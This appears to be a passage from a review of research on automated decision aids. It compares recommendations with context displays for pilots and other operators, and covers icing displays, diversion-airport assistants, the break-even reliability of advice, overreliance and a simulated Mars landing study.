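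The status display may have done harm because it gave only the machine's conclusion about where the ice was, and the pilots had little besides the feel of the aircraft to check it against. A pilot who believes the ice is on the tail will respond as he was trained to, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to the same action as a wrong command. But he still has to choose the response himself, and while doing so he may notice that the shaking doesn't match the diagnosis. This may be one reason the status display did less harm than commands did.

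Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even if the command is sometimes wrong. They favour a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time. In the emergency they studied, a stall close to the ground, the pilot has to respond at once and a wrong action could be disastrous, so their advice supports both displays. A designer choosing between them has to weigh how often the command will be wrong and how much harm a wrong command would do.

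### How reliable a recommendation has to be

Suppose a crew has good context but no recommendation, and that adding a correct recommendation would improve the outcome by an average of G, while adding an incorrect one would worsen it by an average of L. If the recommendation is correct with probability r, the average change is rG − (1 − r)L. This is positive only when r is greater than L/(L + G), the break-even reliability.

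With invented values of G = 4 and L = 16, the break-even reliability is 16/20, or 80%:

| Reliability | Contribution when right | Contribution when wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +2.8 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| 80% | +3.2 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 90% | +3.6 | −1.6 | +2.0 |

An example makes the values easier to interpret. Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 20, and the crew decide correctly 80% of the time with context alone. If they follow every recommendation, a correct one helps only in the 20% of cases they would have got wrong, so it reduces the average penalty by 0.2 × 20 = 4. An incorrect one leads them to the wrong decision in the 80% of cases they would have got right, so it increases the average penalty by 0.8 × 20 = 16.

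The threshold is 80% because the crew is right 80% of the time on its own. If people always follow the machine and all mistakes are equally serious, a recommendation helps only when the machine is right more often than they would be without it. This holds even if the machine and the crew tend to fail in the same cases. That overlap reduces the number of good decisions the machine spoils and the number of bad ones it corrects by the same amount.

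In the icing data, correct information cut the stall rate by 12 percentage points and incorrect information raised it by 59. By a rough calculation, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time, or 59/(59 + 12), to avoid raising the stall rate. The displays were right 70% of the time. At that reliability, the average stall rate would be about 39%, against 30% for pilots with no aid, so the aid would cause more stalls than it prevented.

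The calculation is limited because it compares having an aid with having none, whereas the rule compares a recommendation with context. It also assumes that the 70% applies evenly to the approaches behind the stall rates, and that pilots would respond to a wrong message in the same way however often the display had been right before. The second assumption may be wrong, because a pilot who has seen a display fail three times in ten has more reason to doubt it than one who has seen it fail once in a career.

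### Whether people catch a bad recommendation

Real crews don't follow every recommendation. If the crew in the invented example spot half of the wrong ones and use their own judgment instead, L falls from 16 to 8 and the break-even reliability falls from 80% to 67%. A machine that is right 75% of the time would then be worth having, although it would harm a crew that spotted none of the wrong recommendations. The designer therefore needs to know how people come to accept a bad recommendation.

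In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots think aloud as they rerouted flights around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots per version. All three versions had the same weather maps and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. In the sketching version, pilots had to draw the routes themselves. In the on-request version, they could also ask the tool to propose a route after setting the worst turbulence and rain they would accept. The automatic version let pilots sketch routes and request them, and it also proposed a route as soon as the case began.

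One of the four cases was designed to expose a flaw in the software, which treated the weather forecast as certain. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms, and the automatic version proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might have grown together before the aircraft arrived. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose that route, compared with three of those who could request a proposal and four of those who received one automatically.

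The difference is in the direction the researchers expected, but the groups were small. If the version of the tool had no effect, a gap of at least three pilots between the first and last groups would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

The pilots with the automatic version weren't simply obeying it, since nine of the ten worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five with the sketching version and three with the on-request version. Several of them worked out a western route but rejected it because it passed through moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They then accepted the computer's eastern route by default, without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

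A pilot can therefore search for alternatives, as good practice requires, and still judge his own idea more strictly than the machine's. A designer who only checks whether pilots look at other options would miss this. It might help if the display applied the same tests to every route, including the recommended one, and showed the results together.

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because it doesn't say how the design changed what the pilots thought about. They had a better explanation for an earlier case, in which every pilot went north around a storm. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the map and saw how close the shorter route ran to the storm. Six of these ten pilots took a wider path. Of the 20 pilots whose software could propose a route, 18 accepted the shorter one, often after looking only at a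 map of the whole country.

Both paths were reasonable in that case, and all three groups could see the same weather. The groups differed in whether their task made them look closely at the place where the forecast mattered. The researchers had not predicted the effect, and they admit that they had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast, much as the pilots with the automatic version did.

Sketching did not stop one pilot from making the same mistake as the computer and choosing the eastern route to San Antonio. He saw no recommendation and reasoned forward from the facts, but he picked one waypoint at a time, each time avoiding the nearest bad weather, and never compared whole routes. He later said that the western route was clearly better.

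People catch more errors when they can see what the machine has left out. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, a study of software for reassigning reconnaissance assets at short notice, supports adding context to a recommendation when the automation is imperfect. The idea was that operators who can see the factors affecting a mission can judge whether the data behind the recommendation suit that mission. Designers can also choose whether to show the context or the recommendation first.

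People also reject good recommendations, and even considering one takes effort. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes an algorithm that accounts for both when deciding whether to give advice. In the invented example, the average change was +2 at 90% reliability. It falls to +1 if the crew accept only half of the recommendations, regardless of which are right, and to zero if considering each one also takes time and attention worth 1.

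Their algorithm therefore learns from a person's past decisions and stays silent when the advice isn't worth the interruption or when it estimates that the person is less than 50% likely to accept the advice. In tests with simulated people on five datasets, it gave better results than comparable systems that ignored the person's habits.

An adviser that speaks only when someone is likely to listen may say nothing to a doctor who is certain and wrong. As Wolczynski and colleagues note, people who are more confident in a decision are less likely to accept advice against it, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In a high-stakes setting, an objection that the doctor will probably reject may still be worth raising, if the one time in five that she accepts it could save a patient.

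### Rare cases and time pressure

A machine's average reliability can hide poor performance in the cases that matter most. Suppose a machine is right 98% of the time in ordinary conditions, which make up 95% of cases, and only 40% of the time in the other 5%. Its overall reliability is about 95%, well above the 80% threshold. But if the crew decide correctly half of the time in unusual conditions using context alone, the machine's recommendations make their decisions worse when they most need help.

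The rule should therefore apply separately to each type of case. The machine could recommend an action in ordinary conditions and show only context in unusual ones, but it would have to recognise which conditions it is in. The flight-planning software could not have done so, because it had no way to represent the possibility that a forecast was wrong. It would have proposed a route through uncertain weather in the same way as a route through a clear sky.

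In the icing experiment, wrong information did pilots more harm when the icing was unfamiliar, presumably because they had less experience to test it against. In unusual cases, the machine can be less reliable and the person less able to catch its mistakes, so the loss from a wrong recommendation may be greater in those cases even if it is smaller on average.

Time pressure usually strengthens the case for a recommendation. A crew with ten minutes to study a display of three airports might choose correctly 80% of the time. With 20 seconds, they might not finish reading it, and their accuracy could fall to 55%. Under the simple assumptions above, the break-even reliability would also fall to 55%. The same reasoning supports giving pilots a command display for a stall. But people in a hurry also have less time to check the machine's recommendations, so they will catch fewer of its errors.

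The comparison also depends on how well the designer has presented the context. A recommendation will look valuable if the alternative is a screen too cluttered to read in time. Before adding a recommendation, it is worth finding out how much of the gain a clearer display would provide.

### Speed and lost learning

*System Status Display Evaluation* (Summers, 1988) measured how much pilots can gain when a display tells them what to do. Twelve pilots from the Douglas Aircraft Company's flight operations department flew approaches in a DC-10 simulator. To imitate the heaviest workload, they flew by hand in moderate turbulence, without help from a first officer. Each approach lasted about nine minutes and included three faults in the fuel or hydraulic system.

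All the pilots had a display of the state of the system. For half of their approaches they also had a paper checklist, in which they looked up the procedure for each fault. For the other half, the display itself told them which component to switch and how, and it removed each step once they had completed it. The outcomes differed considerably:

| How the pilot handled the fault | Paper checklist | Steps on the display |
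|---|---|---|
| Correctly, following the procedure | 38% | 66% |
| Correctly, but not following the procedure | 16% | 7% |
| Completed, with errors along the way | 30% | 22% |
| Incorrectly or not completed | 16% | 5% |

When the steps were on the display instead of a paper checklist, the share of faults that the pilot handled incorrectly or left unfinished fell by more than two thirds. The paper checklist also took about twice as long, and all 12 pilots preferred the display. These are large benefits for someone flying an aircraft alone with a failing hydraulic system.

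But Summers noticed that pilots were responding to the steps without diagnosing the problem. Some of the work had become what he called a game of clearing the instructions off the screen. Both groups of trials involved recommendations, since the paper checklist also named actions. But the checklist had branches, such as what to do if the pressure remained low, and pilots had to determine the state of the system before choosing one, whereas the display selected the branch for them.

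This is the experimenter's observation, and the study did not measure how well the pilots understood the faults. None of its conditions involved a wrong procedure, so it measured only the gain from correct instructions. Summers asked what would happen when the steps on the screen failed to fix the fault and the pilot had to take over with little idea of what he had already done or why.

Losses in understanding can also add up over time. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) describes three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI recommendations and explanations. The experiments tested whether people would also learn about nutrition, as they might from a knowledgeable friend.

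In the second experiment, participants made their own choice first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. Their decisions improved, but they didn't learn. Participants who received an explanation without a recommendation, and so had to decide for themselves, did learn. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that these participants engaged more deeply with the explanation because they needed it to decide.

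The finding matters for professions in which people learn by doing the job. A junior doctor who follows correct recommendations for a year may treat her patients well but finish the year less able to work without the machine. The break-even rule would not count this loss of skill, because it scores each decision separately. A hospital could account for it by including the decisions she will make later, when the machine is unavailable or wrong. However, decisions about meals differ greatly from those in medicine or flying, and professionals have training and colleagues to learn from, so the effect may be smaller for them.

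### When a recommendation is the better choice

Computers are good at searching through many options, which people often do poorly. In another of Layton and colleagues' cases, a flight from Oakland to Joliet could pass north or south of a line of storms. The southern gap looked easier on the map, but strong headwinds lay beyond it. Four of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. Of the 20 pilots whose software could propose a route, 19 went north.

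The sketching pilots also had trouble in the San Antonio case, where the computer's own proposal was poor. Two of them made six attempts at a route before accepting one, and another went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. In an emergency, a crew may not have time for six attempts or fuel for such a detour. Layton and colleagues argue that keeping people involved is not enough to prevent bad decisions, because people make errors too.

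With the on-request version, the pilot has to think about what he wants before the computer proposes anything. Pilots got nearly all of the benefit from it in the Oakland case, where nine of the ten went north. But in the San Antonio case, its users explored fewer directions than either of the other groups and tended to look at less weather information, so having to ask for a recommendation didn't make them examine it more thoroughly.

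The case for giving novices recommendations is that they are less accurate on their own, so a less reliable machine can still help them. If a trainee would choose correctly 60% of the time and a specialist 95%, a machine that is right 85% of the time would improve the trainee's accuracy and reduce the specialist's, provided both always followed it. But trainees are less able to spot the machine's mistakes and have more to lose from not learning. None of the experiments described here shows whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks. Layton and colleagues found no relationship between flying experience and performance, but their volunteers averaged 9,300 hours as commercial pilots, so none were real beginners.

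The argument for recommending an action is strongest when the machine is more accurate than the person in every type of case that matters. The person then does best by following it, since she is more likely to be wrong than right each time she overrules it. A good average accuracy is not enough to meet this condition. The best language model in Yuan and colleagues' simulated cockpit succeeded 72.6% of the time, below both the 80% threshold in the invented example and the 83% threshold from the icing figures. Those thresholds belong to other tasks, but they give an idea of the standard a cockpit recommendation might have to meet.

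An accurate machine doesn't guarantee a better result when a person is in charge. Wolczynski and colleagues report that in high-stakes settings, a person and an AI system working together often don't outperform whichever of the two does better alone. One reason is that people don't reliably know which recommendations to reject. If the machine does better alone, a designer may ask whether a person should be making the decision, which involves authority and accountability as well as accuracy.

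*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments on the "degree of automation" and found the same trade-off between normal work and failures. The degree rises when a machine takes over a later stage of a task, so a display that recommends an action has a higher degree than one that only analyses the situation. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it worsens situation awareness and recovery from failures.

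Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about predicting performance from such findings because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from how the parts interact. A result from a laboratory task with one operator and one automated function may not hold in a control room where several people share the work and compare what they see. Jamieson and Skraaning would rather build design principles from evidence from particular settings than deduce performance from a general scale.

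Their objection also applies to the break-even rule if a designer takes the values of G and L from someone else's experiment. The 83% figure comes from an experiment with 27 pilots and two types of ice, in which the displays were wrong in three cases out of ten. A team designing a diversion assistant would need its own figures from crews who fly with the display alone and crews who also see a recommendation, which should sometimes be wrong.

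## An experiment with 32 pilots choosing a diversion airport

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues put 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator and gave them one of four versions of a diversion assistant. The researchers left a gap in the assistant's data that a careful pilot could notice.

### The interviews behind the experiment

Diversions are rare, but they can go badly wrong. After Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 left Crete for Hanover, its landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned fuel faster than planned. Zagreb was close, but the captain tried to reach Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

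Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, cite this flight as an example of commercial goals leading to a poor decision. They showed eight experienced pilots two mock-ups of an assistant. One ranked the surrounding airports by criteria the pilot had set. Throughout the flight, the other flagged facts that needed attention, but it ranked nothing. Five pilots preferred the ranking and two preferred the flags, but five also said they would like a combination.

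The pilots would not trust such a system blindly, but they also didn't want to judge its accuracy during an emergency. One said that this would take more of his attention than making the decision himself. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of AI support for decisions about sepsis, notes that these findings rest on pilots' perceptions, not observed behaviour. To observe behaviour, the researchers needed a version that pilots could use in flight.

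### Four versions of one assistant

All four versions ran on a tablet beside the simulator and shared the map, table and data box described earlier. Eight pilots used each version.

| Version | During normal flight | After an emergency begins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Not available | Airports listed by flying time, with no colours |
| Recommendations | Not available | Airports ranked by score, up to three recommended, problems in yellow or red |
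| Continuous support | Airports listed by flying time, problems in yellow or red | The same table, with the colours adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | As for continuous support | As for recommendations |

The plain table and continuous support both give pilots context for action, but with the plain table the software interprets less and leaves pilots to decide which figures are a problem.

The researchers used a scoring formula, which they had tuned by hand, in place of an AI. It gave each airport a subscore on every criterion, such as fuel or crosswind, multiplied each subscore by a weight and added up the results. Falling short of a criterion lowered an airport's score more than exceeding it by the same amount raised it.

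In an invented example, an airport earns one point for every 10 minutes of fuel above a 30-minute minimum, and fuel points count double. It earns one point for every 5 knots of crosswind below a 15-knot limit and loses four for every 5 knots above it. An airport with 50 minutes of fuel and a 10-knot crosswind scores 4 + 1 = 5. Another with 70 minutes and 20 knots scores 8 − 4 = 4, so it ranks lower despite the extra fuel. With a one-point penalty, it would score 7 and rank first. An airport crowded with diverted aircraft loses no points, because no criterion covers traffic.

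Zhang and colleagues argue that the formula uses so many criteria that pilots can't follow it, just as they couldn't follow the workings of a neural network. That comparison is reasonable for a test of how people respond to a ranking. But if a language model gave fluent reasons for its choice, pilots might find it more persuasive, or find more to object to.

### Three emergencies

The pilots came from four German airlines. Two were captains and 30 were first officers. Their median experience was 2,500 flying hours, and the four groups were similar, with medians between 2,450 and 2,750. Each pilot flew alone, thought aloud and met the same three emergencies in the same order. They had to name an airport but did not have to fly there. The researchers told them that the AI used only the information in the table, and encouraged them to consider anything they would on a real flight.

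In the first scenario, an engine failed as the aircraft climbed out of Geneva towards London. The assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large airport with excellent facilities. Geneva was closer, but it was surrounded by mountains and the researchers had added a crosswind. They wanted an easy case in which the assistant did well, so that pilots would begin with some trust in it. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle.

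In the second scenario, a passenger appeared to be having a heart attack while the plane was over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The assistant recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it. The researchers had expected resistance because four pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would rather stay in Europe and fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife. Fourteen of the 32 said they would normally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

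Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table also chose Casablanca, so the recommendation probably had little to do with the agreement. The researchers had planned to test a recommendation that pilots dislike, and the scenario therefore didn't provide that test.

The third scenario contained the gap. About an hour before landing at Hamburg, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport for at least several hours. The assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights to Hamburg would be diverting there too. A pilot interviewed by Zhang and colleagues in 2023 had faced this situation. He landed at an airport on the way instead, because he feared that a long queue in the air would leave him with too little fuel to land anywhere but Hanover.

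The assistant had no traffic data, although one of the 2023 mock-ups had included a warning about heavy traffic. The researchers also gave Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig slightly poor weather to make Hanover look better. A pilot who asked what the airline wanted learned that it preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. If a pilot mentioned traffic, the researchers replied, as a controller would have, that Hanover was already running out of room.

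### Who thought about the traffic

Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as overreliant if he or she chose Hanover without considering traffic. The pilots who went elsewhere also gave their reasons:

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
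| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Everything on the screen was true, unlike in the icing experiment, where the displays sometimes gave the wrong diagnosis. The danger came from a fact that the screen did not show, and pilots who were given recommendations missed it far more often than pilots who were given the plain table.

Zhang and colleagues tested this difference with Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. Seven of the 16 pilots who used these two versions made the mistake. If the version made no difference, each of the 11,440 possible sets of seven pilots would be equally likely to make it. In 232 of those sets, at least six pilots are from the recommendations group. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance is therefore 232/11,440, or about 0.02.

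That probability is one-sided, which means it counts only gaps in the direction the researchers had predicted. Counting gaps in both directions doubles it to 0.04. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the plain table and the other two versions (p = 0.14 for continuous support and 0.28 for the version with both). A strict correction for three comparisons would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the result for recommendations is slightly above that. The mistake was six times as common with recommendations, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 39 times.

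The evidence that recommendations did harm compared with a plain table is therefore suggestive, but the evidence that continuous support did less harm than recommendations is much weaker. Recommendations differed significantly from the plain table and continuous support did not. This doesn't show that continuous support did less harm, because neither test compared it with recommendations.

The same method can compare recommendations directly with continuous support. Six of eight pilots made the mistake with recommendations and four of eight with continuous support, ten in all. There are 8,008 ways to pick ten pilots from 16, and in 2,436 of them at least six belong to the recommendations group. The one-sided probability is therefore about 0.30, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly a third of the time. Three of eight pilots made the mistake with the combined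 version, and comparing that group with the recommendations group gives a probability of about 0.16. Continuous support may well reduce overreliance, but eight pilots per group are too few to establish this.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, but the pilots' stated reasons weaken that case further. Only three of the eight pilots who used continuous support alone gave traffic as a reason, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations. Two pilots with the plain table avoided the mistake because Berlin was closer, and did not mention traffic. If the test counts only pilots who mentioned traffic, even the difference between the plain table (five pilots) and recommendations (two pilots) has a one-sided p-value of about 0.16.

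"Overreliance" also poorly describes what some of these pilots did. A pilot with the plain table who chose Hanover had overlooked something, not followed a machine. The word fits the recommendations group better. Three of its pilots set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options, and two of those three thought of the traffic. None of the five who considered the recommended airports did. This fits the idea that backward reasoning narrows what people think about, but pilots who like to work things out for themselves may also be more likely both to ignore recommendations and to remember traffic.

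### What the red marks did

The type of support also influenced which airport the pilots chose. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Berlin, but none of the eight with recommendations did. The group with continuous support split evenly between Berlin and Hanover.

Berlin was one of the airports with a slightly wet runway marked in red, and many pilots found these marks hard to ignore. Pilots with the plain table saw the same information in ordinary type, and either dismissed it in a few words or didn't mention it. One pilot with continuous support said she had looked at Hanover because of the red, although she knew the braking conditions were fine. Three of the eight pilots in her group leaned towards airports without highlights.

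A mark against one airport can therefore work as a recommendation for another. A table that shows less red for the familiar alternate than for the other airports comes close to recommending it, by the test given earlier. The experiment can't separate the effect of the colours from the effect of the ranking, because the recommendations version had both. A fifth version with a ranking and no colours would have helped.

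### Decision times

Zhang and colleagues expected continuous support to be slower than recommendations, since pilots would have to reach a decision themselves. It wasn't. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with any of the AI versions than with the plain table:

| Version | Time saved against the plain table | p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 85 seconds | 0.066 |
| Continuous support | 99 seconds | 0.025 |
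| Both | 119 seconds | 0.006 |

The three AI versions did not differ significantly. Gaining a minute and a half matters when one engine is out, and pilots could get most of that gain without a recommendation.

In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073; 95% confidence interval from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster). Zhang and colleagues count this as significant because they use a threshold of 0.1 for decision times, but the more usual threshold is 0.05. Pilots with the plain table decided about as fast as those with either recommendations or continuous support alone. With a passenger in danger, most pilots checked only the nearest airport, which they could do quickly without AI.

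When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry, and decision times did not differ significantly between versions.

Timing started when the pilot opened the assistant or switched it to emergency mode, so it excluded any time that pilots with continuous support had spent studying the table beforehand. This is a fair way to measure delay in an emergency, but it doesn't show that these pilots did less work overall.

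### Plans made in advance

The pilots' speed in the medical emergency seems to come from having studied the table earlier. The aircraft was over open sea with few airports in reach, so pilots could decide in advance where to go in an emergency. Five of the eight pilots with continuous support relied on such a plan. With the combined version, six of the eight used the recommendation to confirm an airport they already had in mind.

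Pilots who received only recommendations also tried to plan ahead, but had only the simulator's instruments to help them. When the emergency came, they were more likely to start from the recommended airport and look for reasons against it. They saw the same recommendation of Casablanca as the pilots with the combined version, but had to spend time checking it.

Interruptions undid much of this preparation. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine before turning to the diversion. By then the aircraft had flown a long way, and they had to work out again which airports were near. Some of the benefit remained, though. All eight pilots with recommendations started from the recommended airports, while six of the eight with continuous support came up with their own options.

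The closure of Hamburg upset the plans in a different way, because most pilots had prepared for an emergency that would force them to land quickly and instead had time to look for a convenient airport near their destination. Pilots with the combined version used the recommendations much as pilots with recommendations alone did, and the researchers could not tell whether the two groups reasoned differently. So the evidence that continuous support encourages forward reasoning comes mainly from the first two scenarios, and only the third provides evidence on overreliance.

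These patterns come from what pilots said aloud, which will have left out some of their reasoning. A few pilots also used the recommendations in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. Some edited the criteria until the assistant recommended the airport they preferred, and took this as confirmation. One couldn't get it to recommend his choice, and reconsidered. A recommendation that is hard to change can therefore be useful, but a pilot learns very little by relaxing the criteria until his favourite comes first.

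### What the pilots valued

Thirty of the 32 pilots most valued the quick overview, which all four versions provided, including the plain table. Several pilots said that crews at some airlines fill in much the same table by hand. One said that a thorough comparison can take half an hour, and that a crew without the time has to rely on gut feeling.

Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or saw no use in them. One pilot described being tempted to accept Hanover as soon as the system suggested it. Others did not see recommendations as a threat to their authority, because questioning the system is part of their job. All the pilots accepted the coloured hints. One felt "that I'm using the system, not that the system is using me". Seven stressed, however, that a hint has to make sense.

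The pilots also disagreed about what the software should judge. One wanted it to judge only hard facts, such as wind and fuel, and leave softer matters, such as the airline's wishes, to the crew. Another wanted it to recognise when a situation was serious enough that a crew should land somewhere even if that meant breaking a limit. Four pilots pointed out that people have biases too, and that software could bring up a good airport they had overlooked because they didn't know it.

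Nine pilots thought that using the assistant throughout a flight would help them get to know it and keep track of their surroundings. Half of the pilots in the study had performed one diversion or none.

### The limits of the simulator

Airliners have two pilots, but each pilot in the experiment worked alone. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because pairs would have been much harder to recruit and because airliners may one day fly with a single pilot. In today's cockpits, a second pilot might have asked about the traffic at Hanover. But a second pilot helps less if both have seen the same recommendation. One captain in the study said he waits for his first officer to speak before giving his own opinion, because a first officer who hears the captain's opinion first will usually agree.

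The pilots also lacked some of their normal charts and calculation tools, and had only brief exchanges with people playing the airline and air traffic control. On a real flight, a crew heading for Hanover would have to speak to a controller, who would probably mention the congestion. The crew would then probably lose time and fuel, which would matter more if they had little fuel left.

Each pilot faced the gap once, after two scenarios in which the assistant had done well. That is realistic, since a system good enough to install would usually be right. But the result only shows how pilots handle the gap the first time, and a pilot who has once arrived over a crowded alternate may ask about traffic every time afterwards.

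### Process-oriented support

Zhang and colleagues used these results to develop a proposal they call process-oriented support. The designer first studies how people reach a decision and what they find hardest about it, then designs the AI to help with that difficulty instead of giving the final answer. The pilots found it hardest to gather information from many places. For pathologists, the hardest part can be finding a tiny tumour in a huge image, and Zhang and colleagues cite a system that directs pathologists to suspicious areas without revealing how it has classified those areas.

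Recommendations are optional in this scheme and come near the end, to confirm or challenge a choice the person has already formed. Explanations should help people see whether the information fits their goal, and people should be able to adjust the system when the information doesn't fit. Zhang and colleagues regard Miller's evaluative AI as a special case for decisions where comparing hypotheses is the hard part.

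The interviews and the decision times support the proposal better than the overreliance figures do. The pilots' main difficulty was collecting information, and help with that made them faster after the engine failure. But the plain table also collected the information, and fewer pilots missed the traffic with it than with any other version. A designer could reasonably conclude that it is best to start with the table and test each added colour or ranking separately.

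In later accounts, the researchers describe their findings more confidently than their data justify. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) say that continuous support "led to less overreliance" than recommendations, but they don't mention how uncertain that comparison is. They do add to the proposal the condition that people must be able to dismiss or correct poor output easily.

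The group does not appear to have repeated the experiment with pilots. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), another team's study of medical emergencies, suggests that its displays may have worked as process-oriented support, because doctors often formed an initial decision while the display was still gathering findings about the patient. In such emergencies the software gets information no earlier than the doctors do, so it can't have a recommendation ready when they start.

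*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up by members of the original team. In it, 21 people, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio of funds for an imaginary client. Each used two assistants based on the language model GPT-4o. One recommended funds to buy or sell. The other asked for the person's plan and reasons, then returned the text with comments on what the person had missed.

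Commenting on the plan took people about 17 minutes, twice as long as using recommendations, largely because they had to write the plan first. Their portfolios covered three more countries on average, compared with 2.3 more after recommendations, but recommendations improved the balance between industries slightly more. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, and the researchers chose not to run significance tests. With recommendations, more people felt confident in their decisions (86% versus 67%), but fewer were satisfied once they saw how the investments had performed (43% versus 67%).

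The pilots' preferences split evenly between the two assistants. Some liked recommendations because they offered ideas that were not tied to the pilot's own thinking, which is what someone who has overlooked the best option needs. The researchers noticed that comments on a finished plan can come too late, after a pilot has decided what to do. They suggest offering help while the pilot is still weighing a rough idea. The researchers did not plant errors in either assistant, so the experiment cannot show which one would have left pilots better able to catch a mistake.

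## Adding a recommendation without replacing the person's judgment

Some people could not use comments on their investment plan because the plan was already finished. But a recommendation that appears immediately can come too early, before the person has formed a view to compare it with. A designer who has decided to recommend an action still has to choose what the crew see first, whether they commit to an answer before the advice appears, what the machine explains, how it shows its confidence, and how far the crew can change the machine's criteria.

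In Zhang and colleagues' combined version, pilots could study the surrounding airports throughout the flight before any recommendation appeared. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have also tested giving context before advice, in a series of experiments about landing on Mars.

### Context before advice: a simulated Mars landing

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked people recruited online to play the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decide whether a probe should follow a proposed path to the surface or abort. The experiment had two phases with 90 participants each, and participants needed no experience of the task. They watched training videos, did six practice rounds and then judged ten landings with no time limit.

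Some participants saw nothing about the conditions at Mars. Others saw three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, any dust storms, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A third set saw the same screens and had to answer a question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Everyone then saw six charts of factors such as heating and acceleration along the proposed path, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. Half of the groups also had to mark each chart as good, bad or maybe.

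All participants then chose to land or abort before seeing the AI's recommendation. After seeing it, they could keep or change their answer. The "AI" was a fixed script whose recommendations were always right in the first phase but only 60% of the time in the second. The wrong recommendations came in particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not reveal to the participants.

Before they saw the perfect AI's recommendation, people who had no information about conditions already agreed with it in 60–85% of landings, compared with 80–95% for people who had that information. Differences between groups this large, relative to the variation within them, would be very unlikely if the information had no effect (F(2,82) = 10.4, p = 0.0001).

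This AI was always right, so people whose decisions matched its recommendation before they saw it were right too. Once people saw the recommendation, agreement was around 90% in every group, because those without context changed their minds more often. The final decisions alone would have shown no benefit from context, even though it had helped people understand the situation instead of just following the AI.

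The flawed AI was right 60% of the time, so someone who judged every landing correctly would agree with it 60% of the time, but someone with poor judgment could agree just as often. For example, a person who accepted four of the six correct recommendations and two of the four wrong ones would also agree with six out of ten, but would judge only six of the ten landings correctly. Overall agreement is therefore a weak measure of judgment. Context had no statistically significant effect on agreement (p = 0.08).

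Agreement with the wrong recommendations is more informative, and context reduced it significantly (F(2,82) = 8.1, p = 0.0006). But the people with the most context still agreed with about 40% of the wrong recommendations, even though they had seen the conditions and committed to an answer first.

People who had context also reported more mental demand and effort in both phases. They found the task less frustrating than people without it did when the AI was perfect, but not when it was flawed. Having to mark the six charts increased mental demand and frustration and did not significantly improve agreement in either phase.

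Everyone in the experiment received recommendations, so it tested the effect of adding context to advice, not of giving context alone. After the context groups had judged whether conditions were safe, the AI also told them its own judgment, which was always right, even in the second phase. Part of the benefit may have come from this reliable second opinion instead of the three screens.

The context also matched the AI's weakness unusually well, because the AI failed in certain weather and the screens showed the weather. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the errors so that novices could detect them. At Hanover, the display omitted the decisive fact, so closer attention to the table would not have revealed it.

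The journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (2024), says that participants could pinpoint the limits of the AI's abilities. Rejecting more of the wrong advice fits this claim but doesn't prove it, because a person who refuses to land in any dust storm will reject the same recommendations without having noticed that the AI fails in storms.

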